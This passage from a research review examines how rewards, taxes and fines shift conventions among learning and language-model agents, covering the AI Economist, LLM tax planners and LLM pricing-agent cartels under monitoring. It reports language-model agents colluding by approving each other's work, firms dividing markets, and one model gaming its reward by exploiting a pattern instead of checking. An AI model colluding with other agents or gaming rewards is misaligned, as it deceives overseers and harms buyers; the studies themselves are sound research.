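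This is encouraging for an operator that wants to establish a cooperative convention among fresh agents, but it may not help change a settled one. An agent that has just watched its partner choose LOCAL many times has much less reason to assume that the two of them will make the same choice.

The pairs did not seem to form conventions in these tests. At a cost of 0.25, Opus queried 56% of the time and both agents finished correctly in 31% of episodes, as expected if each agent decided independently. Sol's figures at intermediate costs fit the same pattern. If each pair had settled on QUERY or LOCAL together, success would have been nearly as common as querying. The gradual decline in the averages is therefore compatible with the step in Qian's experiment, where agents could watch their neighbours over many rounds and gather in one place.

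### When the partner's choice is certain

The response became much more abrupt when the researchers removed doubt about the partner by scripting it to query every time. They varied the model's own share of the team reward, α. With two agents, the model gains α points from a successful query and gives up 0.35 plus the cost, so QUERY is the better choice when α is greater than 0.35 + cost.

Sol queried in none of its decisions when querying would lose 0.05 points, in 69% when it made no difference, and in all of them when it would gain 0.05. In the same three cases, Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia, queried in 0%, 3% and nearly 100% of its decisions. For these models, an operator that can guarantee what the other agents will do can predict quite accurately how much extra reward is needed to change a model's choice.

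Other models did not follow their own payoffs so closely. Fable 5 queried in 98% of the decisions where QUERY would lose it points, and Opus in 46%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss and put protecting the partner first. Yet Fable rarely queried in the full game, so an operator can't assume a model's response to payoffs in a simple test will carry over to a more complicated task.

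Larger groups are also harder to move, because the team reward requires every agent to succeed. With ten agents at the standard payoffs, each of the other nine must be almost 99% likely to query before QUERY is worthwhile. Opus queried 90% of the time in pairs but only 15% in groups of ten, while Sol still queried 96% of the time in groups of ten.

Agents rewarded for an outcome can also achieve it in a way the operator did not intend. The researchers let models rewrite their own instructions to increase their scores. Muse Spark 1.1, from Meta, raised its team success from 22% to 100% while making almost no queries. It had learned that the option with the highest listed value was always the unsafe one. Its success fell to 12.5% when the researchers broke that pattern, and to zero when they reversed it. An operator that wants agents to check each other's work should therefore reward useful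 checks as well as good results.

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) reports that payoffs shaped behaviour more effectively than system prompts in a simulation of farmers sharing a river. However, in the version with adjustable payoffs, a game-theory solver computed the farmers' choices, so the result is not evidence about how language models respond to payoffs.

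### Stopping a reward after agents have settled

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) comes closest to a settle, change, remove test with language-model agents. In the study, agents began to collude by accepting each other's work while a reward was in place. The researchers then stopped the reward, removed the agents' chat channel or wiped their memory. The table gives the share of later episodes in which the agents still colluded, split by whether they had made an explicit agreement beforehand.

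| Change | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, explicit agreement | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, no explicit agreement | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, explicit agreement | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no explicit agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stops, agents not told | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Chat removed | 96% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

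The agents almost always kept colluding after the reward ended, even when they knew it had ended. They still rejected planted faulty work as reliably as fresh agents did, so they were not simply repeating the same verdict. The sample is small, with 15 histories of collusion per model and about five later episodes per history. The result is also less striking because the agents lost nothing by colluding after the reward ended, and so had little reason to change.

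The effect of wiping memory suggests that an intervention can have a lasting effect on language-model agents through what they remember as well as through the game's payoffs. An operator that has established a good convention should be careful about clearing the agents' memories soon afterwards. Clearing memories may also end a harmful convention when withdrawing the reward doesn't. However, clearing one agent at a time could fail if the others teach it the old convention again. In the naming game, Llama 3.1 agents whose first interaction failed switched to their partner's letter 97% of the time.

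*Sticky Collusion* removes a reward that was present while the collusion formed. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have let language-model agents settle on a convention, introduced a new reward or tax against it, and then withdrawn that reward or tax.

The naming game would make such a test fairly simple. Once 24 agents had settled on a letter, the experimenter could tell them that each use of another letter would now earn a bonus of more than 150 points. If they all switched, the bonus would have to last until each agent had completed five interactions using the new letter, so that none remembered the old one. When the bonus stopped, the agents would see the same history as a group that had settled on the new letter without one. They should then keep the new letter, unless it is one that groups of that model tend to abandon, like the weaker letter among the Llama 3.1 agents.

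## Learned tax schedules in the AI Economist

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers set the size of the reward or tax. A program can also learn it by trial and error, as Baumann and colleagues' planner did for two agents in simple games. The AI Economist, developed mainly by researchers at the software company Salesforce, is a larger system of this kind. It learns income-tax rates for a small simulated economy whose members are still learning too.

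Zheng, Trott and colleagues presented *The AI Economist* in 2020 and published a revised version under the same title in *Science Advances* in 2022. The two versions differ in how long training lasts and in what they compare the learned taxes with, so a figure from one doesn't apply to the other. In both, the program that sets the taxes is trained to balance total income against equality. No particular convention is part of that goal, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether a tax can move a group from one convention to another.

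### Gathering, trading and building

In the 2022 version, four or ten agents move around a grid collecting wood and stone, which reappear at random. Building a house takes one unit of each and earns 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Agents can also sell materials to each other on an open market for up to 10 coins a unit. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. Each agent's skill stays fixed throughout the episode.

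Actions also cost effort. In the settings that Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) list in a preprint of the article, a move costs 0.21 units of labour and building a house costs 2.1. With C coins and a total of L units of labour, an agent's utility is:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

With η at 0.23, each extra coin matters less to a richer agent. It is worth about 0.35 units of labour to an agent with 100 coins and about 0.20 to one with 1,000.

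The tax has seven income brackets, which the researchers copied from the 2018 US federal schedule at one coin per $1,000. A program called the planner sets the rate for each bracket between 0% and 100%, in steps of 5 points. Each rate applies only to the part of an agent's income that falls in that bracket, and every agent faces the same schedule. At the end of the tax year, the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares.

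Because the tax revenue is split equally among the agents, each one gets back part of what it pays, so the effective tax rate is lower than the stated rate, especially in a small group. At a stated rate of 40%, an agent loses a net 30 coins of every extra 100 it earns in a group of four, and 36 in a group of ten.

### Equality times productivity

The planner's main objective is the product of two numbers. Productivity is the total number of coins the agents hold. Equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

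- Gini index = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Cᵢ)
- equality = 1 − Gini index × N/(N − 1)
- objective = equality × Σᵢ Cᵢ

Here N is the number of agents and Cᵢ is what agent i holds after tax and redistribution. Equality is 1 when all agents hold the same amount and 0 when one agent holds everything.

This objective strongly favours poorer agents, as multiplying out its terms shows. In a group of four, one more coin adds 2 to the score if the poorest agent gets it, 1.33 if the next poorest does, 0.67 for the third and nothing for the richest. Four agents with 100, 100, 100 and 500 coins therefore score 400, the same as four agents with 100 each. If the planner takes one coin from the richest agent and shares it equally among all four, the score rises by 1.

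The objective doesn't include labour, so a schedule that made every agent work harder for a few more coins could score better while lowering the agents' utility. For the 2022 article, the researchers also trained planners on an objective that counts labour, the average utility of the agents with more weight on those with lower incomes.

### Training without taxes first

The system has two learning loops. In the inner loop, agents adjust their behaviour to increase their own utility after tax. In the outer loop, the planner adjusts the tax rates to increase its objective. Both loops run at the same time, so the agents and the planner have to adapt to each other's changes. The agents share one neural network and all observe the current tax rates, but they behave differently because each also observes its own skill, location and possessions.

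The training in the 2022 article goes as follows. The figures for how quickly the taxes phase in come from the 2021 preprint.

1. The agents learn without taxes for 50 million steps, or about 50,000 episodes. Labour costs start low and rise gradually, because beginners facing the full cost can lose more from working than they earn, and learn to do nothing.
2. Taxes begin, but no rate can exceed 10%. This limit rises to 100% over the next 27 million steps.
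3. The planner at first sets rates almost at random, because its training rewards randomness. This exposes the agents to many different schedules, so they learn how to respond to each. The reward for randomness fades over 50 million steps.
4. After roughly 30 million steps, the planner starts to improve its rates. It and the agents continue learning until the taxed phase has lasted a billion steps, or about a million episodes.

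The 2020 version follows a similar plan with a shorter taxed phase of 400 million steps.

The agents learn to live without taxes before the planner introduces them, which resembles the first two steps of a settle, change, remove test. In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also kept some groups untaxed for comparison.

The AI Economist is a fairly easy test of whether a tax can change settled behaviour. In the 2022 version, the untaxed phase was a twentieth as long as the taxed one, and the article doesn't show that the agents' behaviour had settled before the taxes began. Training also rewarded the agents for continuing to explore, which learners rarely do once a convention is long settled.

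Zheng and colleagues phased in the taxes because high taxes can discourage partly trained agents from learning to work. An agent that has stopped working no longer finds out whether work is worthwhile, so it could remain idle even after the tax falls. In other systems too, an operator that suddenly imposes a heavy tax on agents that learn by trial and error could replace one bad settled outcome with another.

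The planner failed to improve its objective when it began optimising too early, partly because the agents were still behaving poorly and their mistakes distorted its results. An operator can make the same error by judging a new tax before the agents have adjusted to it.

### How much the learned taxes gained

The main comparison is with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the optimal tax rates for an economy with a single period:

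rate = (1 − W)/(1 − W + a × e)

W is the weight the planner puts on people above a given income, and a describes the shape of the income distribution at that income. The elasticity e measures how strongly incomes respond to the share people keep after tax. For example, if W is 0.4 and a is 2, the formula gives a rate of 26% when e is 0.87 and 9% when e is 3.

These are the 2020 results for four agents, averaged over ten runs.

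| Tax schedule | Coins produced | Equality | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 3,285 | 39% | about 1,270 |
| US federal, 2018 | 2,656 | 48% | about 1,270 |
| Saez formula | 2,759 | 52% | 1,435 |
| AI Economist | 2,907 | 57% | 1,664 |

The learned schedule beat the Saez formula by 16%. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47% and reduced production by 11%. The US schedule did no better than having no tax, because its loss in production cancelled out its gain in equality.

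In the 2022 article, the gain over Saez on the same objective was 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. On the objective that counts labour, it was 8% and 2%. The Saez baseline was stronger than in 2020 because the researchers searched for the elasticity that gave the best results, instead of estimating it from observed incomes and tax rates. The best value in the four-agent economy was about 3, while the usual estimate would have been 0.87. The stronger baseline may explain part of the drop from 16% to 12%, but the training also changed.

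The learned taxes had the highest average score on all six maps and for both objectives. The differences were all statistically significant except for one comparison with the US schedule on a ten-agent map. The researchers also tested the planner in a simpler economy with 100 agents and a single period, where the Saez formula should be optimal. The planner learned almost exactly the rates the formula gives, which is good evidence that the training method works.

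*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking depends on the chosen objective and on agents being limited to the actions in the simulation. In the AI Economist, for instance, agents can't hide income. If agents can misreport what they earn, a learned schedule will probably perform worse than it did in training.

The learned schedules are also hard to interpret. In the four-agent economy of 2022, rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. The best rates changed with the map and with which agents had access to the most resources. Repeated runs in the same setting produced similar schedules, so the odd shape isn't just noise. Zheng and colleagues say they cannot give an intuitive explanation for it.

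### Builders and gatherers

The agents learned to specialise without being told to. In the untaxed economy of the 2020 paper, the four agents earned 11.3, 13.3, 16.5 and 22.2 coins per house, depending on their skill. In one typical episode, the least skilled agent only gathered wood and the next only gathered stone. The third built a few houses early, then switched to selling materials, while the most skilled bought materials and built almost all the time.

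Taxes changed how much the agents specialised, though the basic roles remained. Under the Saez schedule, the two least skilled agents gathered less and the most skilled agent spent more of its time gathering for itself. It built less as a result, and it paid the others less for materials. Under the learned schedule, the agents stayed more specialised, which helped production and equality.

A tax can affect agents that never pay it. In the 2022 AI Economist study, when the planner raised the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled agent bought fewer materials and prices fell. The least skilled agents then earned less, although their incomes never reached that bracket. An operator that taxes one group of agents should check what happens to the agents that trade with that group.

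This division of labour resembles a convention in that gathering materials to sell only pays if another agent buys them. But Lewis's definition also requires an alternative that the group could follow instead, and these experiments provide no evidence of one. The most skilled agent has good reason to build regardless of what happened in earlier episodes, so the agents' roles seem to reflect their skills and locations more than the group's history.

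Much of the gain in equality came from moving coins between agents rather than from a change in their roles. As the planner raised rates in three brackets late in training, incomes before tax hardly changed, but incomes after tax became more equal. This part of the gain would disappear if the tax were removed.

### Shifting income between tax years

Agents with high incomes also learned to reduce their tax by earning a lot in some tax years and little in others. This works when tax rates fall as income rises. Suppose the rate is 60% on the first 160 coins and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 96 coins a year, or 192 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second, it pays 128.

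Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming and distinguish it from evasion, because the agents report everything they earn. They observed it under the Saez schedule and the learned one, both of which had lower rates on some higher incomes. It did not appear under the US schedule, where rates only rise with income and an agent does best to earn the same amount every year. Gaming somewhat reduced the revenue from the learned schedule, which still collected the most.

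An operator can remove the incentive by taxing the average of several periods or by keeping rates from falling as income rises. Agents can't use this strategy against a fixed tax on each use of an action, like the tax on Old in the running example, because the total doesn't depend on timing. But any fine or bonus that depends on a count within a period, such as a discount after ten violations, would give agents a similar reason to bunch their actions.

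### A test with people

For the 2020 paper, the researchers also tested a learned schedule on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute episodes for money under no tax, the US schedule, the Saez schedule and the learned one, in random order. The researchers held the planner's rates fixed, without retraining it for people, and divided the bracket limits by three because people earned less than the artificial agents.

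In 51 episodes, the learned schedule scored significantly higher on equality times productivity than no tax did, and about the same as the other two schedules. In a separate batch of 60 episodes, it scored 42 on average utility weighted toward poorer players, significantly higher than the others, which scored between 24 and 37. Its clearest success was therefore on a measure other than the planner's main objective, and the main results include each measure for only one batch.

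The version of the game that people played was also much simpler. The researchers removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, so participants could not earn income by selling materials. Moving and gathering took no effort. Some participants blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the artificial agents did not learn to do.

The researchers also excluded 14 of the 125 episodes because the group produced fewer than 1,000 coins. They mainly wanted to remove episodes with connection problems or inactive players. But a tax can also reduce production by discouraging work, so the cutoff could have hidden some of the worst results of the schedules that discouraged work most. Zheng and colleagues do not endorse the learned schedule for a real economy, and *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*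 (2021), a follow-up that used the same framework, gives a similar warning.

Because the schedules came in random order, some groups played the untaxed episode after a taxed one. The data could therefore show whether people who had just played under a tax behaved differently once it was gone. The researchers used the random order only to control for learning and did not report this comparison.

### Would anything remain without the tax?

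Neither paper's main experiments tested how agents that had adapted to the tax would behave after it was removed. The planner could change rates every tax year, so the agents experienced many increases and cuts, but the researchers did not examine whether the effect of a rate persisted after the rate changed.

In the single-period economy, one can calculate that a tax's effect on work would not last after the tax was abolished. An agent's utility is its income after tax minus a cost that grows with labour to the power of 3.5, so its best amount of work is proportional to the share of income it keeps, raised to the power of 0.4. A flat tax of 50% reduces that amount by about 24%, and abolishing the tax restores it in full. The best amount doesn't depend on what other agents do, so, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the tax affects behaviour only while it is in force.

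The larger economy is harder to predict because the agents trade, but they seem most likely to return to roughly their pre-tax behavior if every rate drops to zero. They see the current tax rates, and the random schedules early in training teach them to respond to whatever rates they see, so they could change back without a long period of relearning. This training makes a tax easier to adjust, but it also makes the tax's effects less likely to last after it is removed.

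A better test would take the fully trained agents, set all tax rates to zero, let learning continue, and compare these agents with the groups that had never paid tax. Testing whether a temporary tax can move a convention would also require an economy with at least two stable ways of organising the same work. For example, agents of equal skill could meet at either of two markets. Each agent would prefer the market that most of the others use, but one market would be better for everyone.

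### Later planners and language-model workers

Other researchers have since used the same economy to test their own planners. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) reports that its planner balanced equality and productivity better than a competing method, which increased equality but greatly reduced production. The agents in that test kept learning while the planner revised the taxes. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) extends the approach to taxation with several groups.

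*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) proposes an alternative to a central tax planner. Its method learns a model of which collective outcomes people prefer and trains the agents on rewards from that model, without adding a tax to the environment. This may suit an operator that can retrain its agents, but a tax is still more practical when the agents belong to somebody else.

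*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the agents and the planner with language models. The 100 workers were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with different skills and written personas. Each chose how many hours to work. The planner could change each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points per tax year. The models' weights stayed fixed, so all learning came from the history in their prompts.

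After a change in tax rates, the workers' utility settled within about 120 steps. Shorter tax years led to much worse results.

| Steps in a tax year | Welfare as a share of the best achievable |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The planner had about 39 tax years when each lasted 8 steps and about 47 when each lasted 128, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain the gap. It probably judged new rates before the workers had finished responding, the same problem that affected the AI Economist's planner when it started too early. The workers' speed is less impressive because their prompts could include whether the last change in hours had raised or lowered their utility, and whether to work more or less as a result.

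With seven brackets, the learned schedule increased welfare by 93% over the US federal schedule. A Saez-style schedule, which the researchers found by searching around the planner's solution, increased it by 114%. A Saez schedule also did better than the learned one in a simpler setting with three brackets. These results do not support the improvement over Saez claimed in the paper's abstract. They do show that a language model can find a good schedule from feedback in its prompt, at least for workers who can't trade and whose skills never change.

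In another experiment, Karten and colleagues let the workers vote each year on whether to replace the planner. With 100 workers, a new planner took over almost every year and reset the tax rates. Welfare jumped when a planner found a very good schedule and drifted when a poor schedule replaced it. This is consistent with a schedule's benefits ending when the schedule does, although the experiment did not include a return to the original rates.

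## Fines and penalties enforced by an operator

A tax on Old applies every time an agent plays Old, while a fine applies only when the operator catches it. If the operator detects a use of Old with probability p and then charges S, playing Old costs p × S on average. An agent that compares average payoffs gives up the old practice when

p × S > its gain from the old practice.

An agent that switches from Old while the others stay gives up 3, so Old stops being an equilibrium when the chance of detection times the fine (p × S) exceeds 3. If the operator detects one in ten uses of Old, the fine must exceed 30. As with a tax, the operator can stop fining once well over 60% of the group uses New.

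Agents that learn by trial and error can respond faster to a rare, large fine than to a tax with the same average cost. The learner described earlier needs 33 plays of Old under a tax of 3.1 before it prefers New. A fine of 31 with a 10% chance of detection also costs 3.1 on average, but a single fine lowers the learner's estimate of Old from 3 to −0.1, below its estimate of 0 for New. About 96% of agents on Old would pay at least one fine within 30 rounds.

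### Collusion between two firms

The clearest recent evidence on operator penalties comes from simulated markets in which language models run competing firms. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with two firms and two products. In each round, both firms decide how much of each product to make. A product's price starts at 100 and falls by 0.5 for every unit on sale. One firm makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs.

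These figures determine what the firms can earn. "Competing" here means that each firm chooses the most profitable quantities given what the other makes.

| What the firms do | Price | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 63 for both products | 1,444 |
| Each makes only its cheaper product | 70 for both products | 1,800 |
| One firm also sells some of the other's product | 60 for that product, 70 for the other | 2,000 for the cheater, 1,200 for its rival |

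Each firm earns 356 more per round by dividing the market than by competing, and buyers pay more. But either firm could earn another 200 by cheating, so the division is not an equilibrium of a single round. It can last only if the firms meet repeatedly and each expects the other to retaliate. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates how patient firms must be if cheating ends the collusion for good. With these profits, a firm keeps to the division if it values the next round's profit at least 36% as much as this round's.

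Collusion of this kind is a convention of the repeated game, because each firm keeps to it as long as the other does. A temporary penalty could have a lasting effect here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where the desired outcome collapses when the fine ends. Competition, the desired outcome here, is an equilibrium of every single round, so a firm that returned alone to the division would lose money. However, even firms with no history of colluding can drift into it without being told to, so collusion might re-emerge after the penalty ends.

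High prices alone don't prove that firms punish rivals for cutting prices. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) test for this punishment by copying a running market, forcing one firm in the copy to cut its price for one round, and comparing the rival's behaviour in the two markets. A firm that only maximises its current profit still follows 29% to 44% of a price cut, so Tran and Yu look for a stronger reaction. Only one of nine language-model pricing agents that acted from prompts alone punished the cut. Others reached high prices through habits such as anchoring on the currency unit.

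Which remedy will work depends on why prices are high. If firms are enforcing collusion, the operator can weaken it by making cheating harder to detect. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, hiding one firm's prices from the other reduced the excess over the competitive price from 22% to 7%. Hiding prices would do little about a firm that ignores its rival and sets high prices because it misreads the market.

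### Missed and false detections

Let f be the chance that the operator wrongly fines a competing firm. Such a firm loses f × S on average, so competing instead of colluding saves it only (p − f) × S in fines on average. This saving must exceed 356 to deter collusion in the market above.

| Chance of fining a colluder | Chance of fining a competitor | Fine needed | Average loss to a firm that competes |
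|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 712 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 890 | 89 |
| 50% | 30% | 1,780 | 534 |
| 20% | 0% | 1,780 | 0 |
| 20% | 10% | 3,560 | 356 |

A larger fine can offset missed violations, provided that firms can pay it. False detections also require a larger fine, which honest firms sometimes have to pay. If the monitor fines honest and violating firms equally often, no fine works. As more firms comply, false detections make up a larger share of fines. At the rates in the second row, if 95% of firms compete, about 79% of the fines fall on firms that did nothing wrong.

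The gain and the penalty must be measured over the same period. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the gain per round with the chance that evidence leads to a sanction within a monitoring window. If the monitor takes five rounds to build a case, the firm has already gained 1,780 by then, so the average penalty must be higher than that.

A fine can also break up collusion without removing the whole gain, because it makes continued collusion less valuable to a firm that is tempted to cheat. If the operator does not fine a firm in the round in which it cheats, an average fine of 328 a round is enough when the firm values the next round at 95% of the current one, and 78 is enough when it values the next round at half. A fine that removes the whole gain is therefore a safe target for patient agents, but higher than necessary for impatient ones.

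### Fixed fines and damages

A cartel can respond to the risk of a penalty by lowering its price without disbanding. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes Joseph Harrington's 2005 model of a cartel that sets prices over time while an authority may detect it. In this model, a fixed fine does not change the price the cartel eventually settles on. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price, and so does a higher chance of detection when the cartel faces damages.

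If the chance of detection doesn't depend on the price level, a fixed fine takes the same amount from the cartel at every price, so the most profitable price stays the same. With damages, each price increase adds to the penalty as well as the profit.

The market in Garra's own experiment can be used to calculate the difference. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 a unit to make, and each firm's share of buyers falls smoothly as its price rises. Each firm earns 22.3 per period if both charge the competitive price of 1.47, and 33.7 if both charge 1.93, the price that maximises joint profit.

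| Average penalty per period | Most profitable price for a cartel |
|---|---|
| None | 1.93 |
| Fixed fine below 11.4 per firm | 1.93 |
| Fixed fine above 11.4 per firm | The cartel does better to disband |
| Half of the overcharge | 1.82 |
| Three quarters of the overcharge | 1.67 |
| 90% of the overcharge | 1.47 |

A fixed fine can end a cartel, but one that is slightly too small achieves nothing. Damages help somewhat even when the operator underestimates what the firms gain, but the operator has to know what the competitive price would have been. An operator that can see only whether agents broke a rule has to use a fixed fine and set it higher than it estimates is necessary.

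### A public table of sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a complete system of monitoring and fines in the two-product market. Before each run, the system published a table of the states a firm could be in, the evidence that would move it from one state to another, and the consequences.

| State | Consequence | Way back to good standing |
|---|---|---|
| Active | None | Already in good standing |
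| Warning | A public notice without a fine | The warning expires |
| Fined | 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, rising with repeated violations, and at least $200 | Clean rounds, or a credit earned through them |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation | The period ends without a new violation |

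A monitor checks the public record of quantities and market shares after every round. It uses fixed thresholds rather than a language model and looks for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, unusually similar output, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false alarms rare and accepted that the monitor would miss some early collusion.

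An enforcer then applies the sanction, using only the moves listed in the table, and records each one in a log that nobody can edit. A firm earns a credit after two clean rounds and can use it to lower its fine by one level. The system blocks this relief while either product is too concentrated, meaning that one firm sells more than about 77% of it. In competition, the leading firm would sell about 64%.

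If firms divided the market perfectly, a fine at the 35% rate would take 630. The operator would have to impose it in more than 56% of rounds to cancel the gain from collusion. At the 100% rate, 20% of rounds would be enough. Because the fine is a share of profit, it doesn't change which quantities earn the most in that round, much like the proportional tax discussed earlier. A fined firm has reason to change because it could then leave the fined state.

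The researchers compared this system with two alternatives. In one, firms received no rules. In the other, a written notice in every prompt prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction, but nothing happened to firms that ignored it. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three small models from 2025. Three pairs used the same model for both firms, and three used two different models. Each pair played 15 runs under each condition, for a total of 90 per condition.

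The main outcome is a collusion tier from 0 to 4, which measures how much more the firms specialised and dominated products than they would if they were competing. A competing firm's cheaper product makes up about 64% of its output. A run falls in tier 4, "severe", if, for example, one product makes up more than about 84% of a firm's output.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Monitoring and fines |
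|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Mean tier, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Mean tier, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Mean tier, GPT-5 Mini with Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Mean tier, Gemini with Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
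| Mean tier, Grok with GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The system reduced the mean tier for all six pairs. Treating each pair as a single observation gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible with six pairs. The researchers chose the fines in pilot tests and fixed them before collecting these results, so they did not tune the system on the runs they report.

### What the fines contributed

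Although the firms could read the table of penalties, the enforcer still sanctioned them in 81 of 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also rejected 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not colluded continuously for long enough. In a published notice from round 25, one firm faced the 100% rate and had no clean rounds to its credit, yet its last fine was in round 11. A firm in that position could reasonably conclude that the stated rate exaggerated its risk.

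The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines. Every round, the system also told each firm its own status, its rival's status and how to recover, including the advice to "diversify across commodities". The written prohibition came with no such feedback. A group given the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the information from that of the fines.

The monitor also punished the patterns that the tier measures. A firm could improve its tier by spreading its output over both products while still making too little of each. Total profit fell from 79,829 to 66,815, but the fall may reflect the fines as well as lower prices, so it doesn't show whether buyers benefited.

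The profit figures also raise doubts about how much the firms gained from collusion. Without rules, the two firms' combined profit over a run equalled about 27.6 rounds of competitive profit. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the study by Lin and colleagues that this one sought to replicate, the firms earned much less than competitors would have. Their specialisation would then have been a habit that reduced their profits, and much smaller fines might have ended it.

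The rules applied from the first round, and in runs with sanctions, the first sanction took effect around round 5 on average. Firms may have begun to specialise by then, but no division between them had been settled for long. The researchers never withdrew the system. The results are therefore good evidence that the system as a whole keeps new agents from colluding, but they provide little evidence about whether it can break up an established cartel or whether its effects would last without enforcement.

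### Penalties that the agents did not know about

Garra's experiment better separates the effect of a financial penalty from the effect of being told about it. Pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods, seeing past prices and their own sales and profits. In one treatment, a regulator deducted expected damages from their profits without telling the agents. A search of the agents' written plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator.

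Each period, the regulator multiplies a running total of the firm's overcharges by the chance of detection and deducts the result. The running total decays by 10% each period. The chance of detection rises when average prices have been high over the last 25 periods and when they have just gone up. Firms therefore pay the expected fine every period instead of being fined at random.

The other treatments were a two-sentence warning and a third seller that chose random prices close to the competitive level. Garra ran each treatment seven times with each of two prompts. The cautious prompt told agents not to undermine profitability. The exploratory prompt encouraged risky pricing and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. The table shows average prices over the last 50 periods.

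| Treatment | Price, cautious prompt | Runs above the competitive price | Price, exploratory prompt | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | 2 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The competitive price is 1.47, or 1.39 with the third seller. With the cautious prompt, expected damages brought prices close to the competitive level, but the evidence is thin. The published significance tests compare the two prompts within each treatment, not the treatments with each other. A drop from seven of seven runs to three of seven has a p-value of about 0.07 by Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small samples.

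The damages also worked better than the deterrence condition predicts. This table shows what a firm would earn if both firms held a price long enough for the penalty to level off.

| Price charged by both firms | Profit before penalty | Penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 22.3 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.56 | 25.8 | 0.1 | 25.7 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 2.1 | 26.9 |
| 1.73 | 31.2 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
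| 1.93 | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

A pair of agents that understood the penalty would have charged about 1.65. Even staying at 1.73, the average price without a regulator, would have earned them more than competing. The agents may have priced lower because they saw profits shrink after raising prices and did not know why. The regulator may also have reduced the gain from collusion enough to make undercutting more tempting. An operator should not rely on either effect with agents that can work out the formula.

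The random seller had the largest effect, but it changes the market instead of penalising anyone. Adding a competitor does not always reduce prices. In Keppo and colleagues' study, three patient language-model agents charged more than two did. Unlike those agents, Garra's third seller ignored the other sellers' prices, so they could not draw it into an arrangement. Keppo and colleagues saw a similar effect when they paired a language model with a simpler learning program whose behaviour they had frozen. Prices ended only 2% above the competitive level.

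Garra's regulator was in place from the first period but could not deduct anything before period 25. Without a regulator, prices often took until about period 150 to stabilise, so the penalties began while the agents were still finding their prices. The regulator then stayed until the end. As in the two-product market, the experiment did not test how a penalty affects a group that has already settled, or what happens when a penalty is removed.

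### Why written prohibitions gave different results

A written rule is much cheaper than a system of fines, but three studies disagree about whether it works.

| | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Garra | Keppo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents choose | Quantities of two products | A price | A price |
| Text | A ban on collusion, market division and output restriction | A warning that high prices may lead to penalties | An instruction to avoid collusion |
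| Result without and with the text | Mean tier 3.10 and 3.02 | Price 1.73 and 1.58 with the cautious prompt, 1.40 and 1.45 with the other | Price 2.31 and 1.04 for patient pairs |
| Runs per condition | 90 | 7 for each prompt | 5 |

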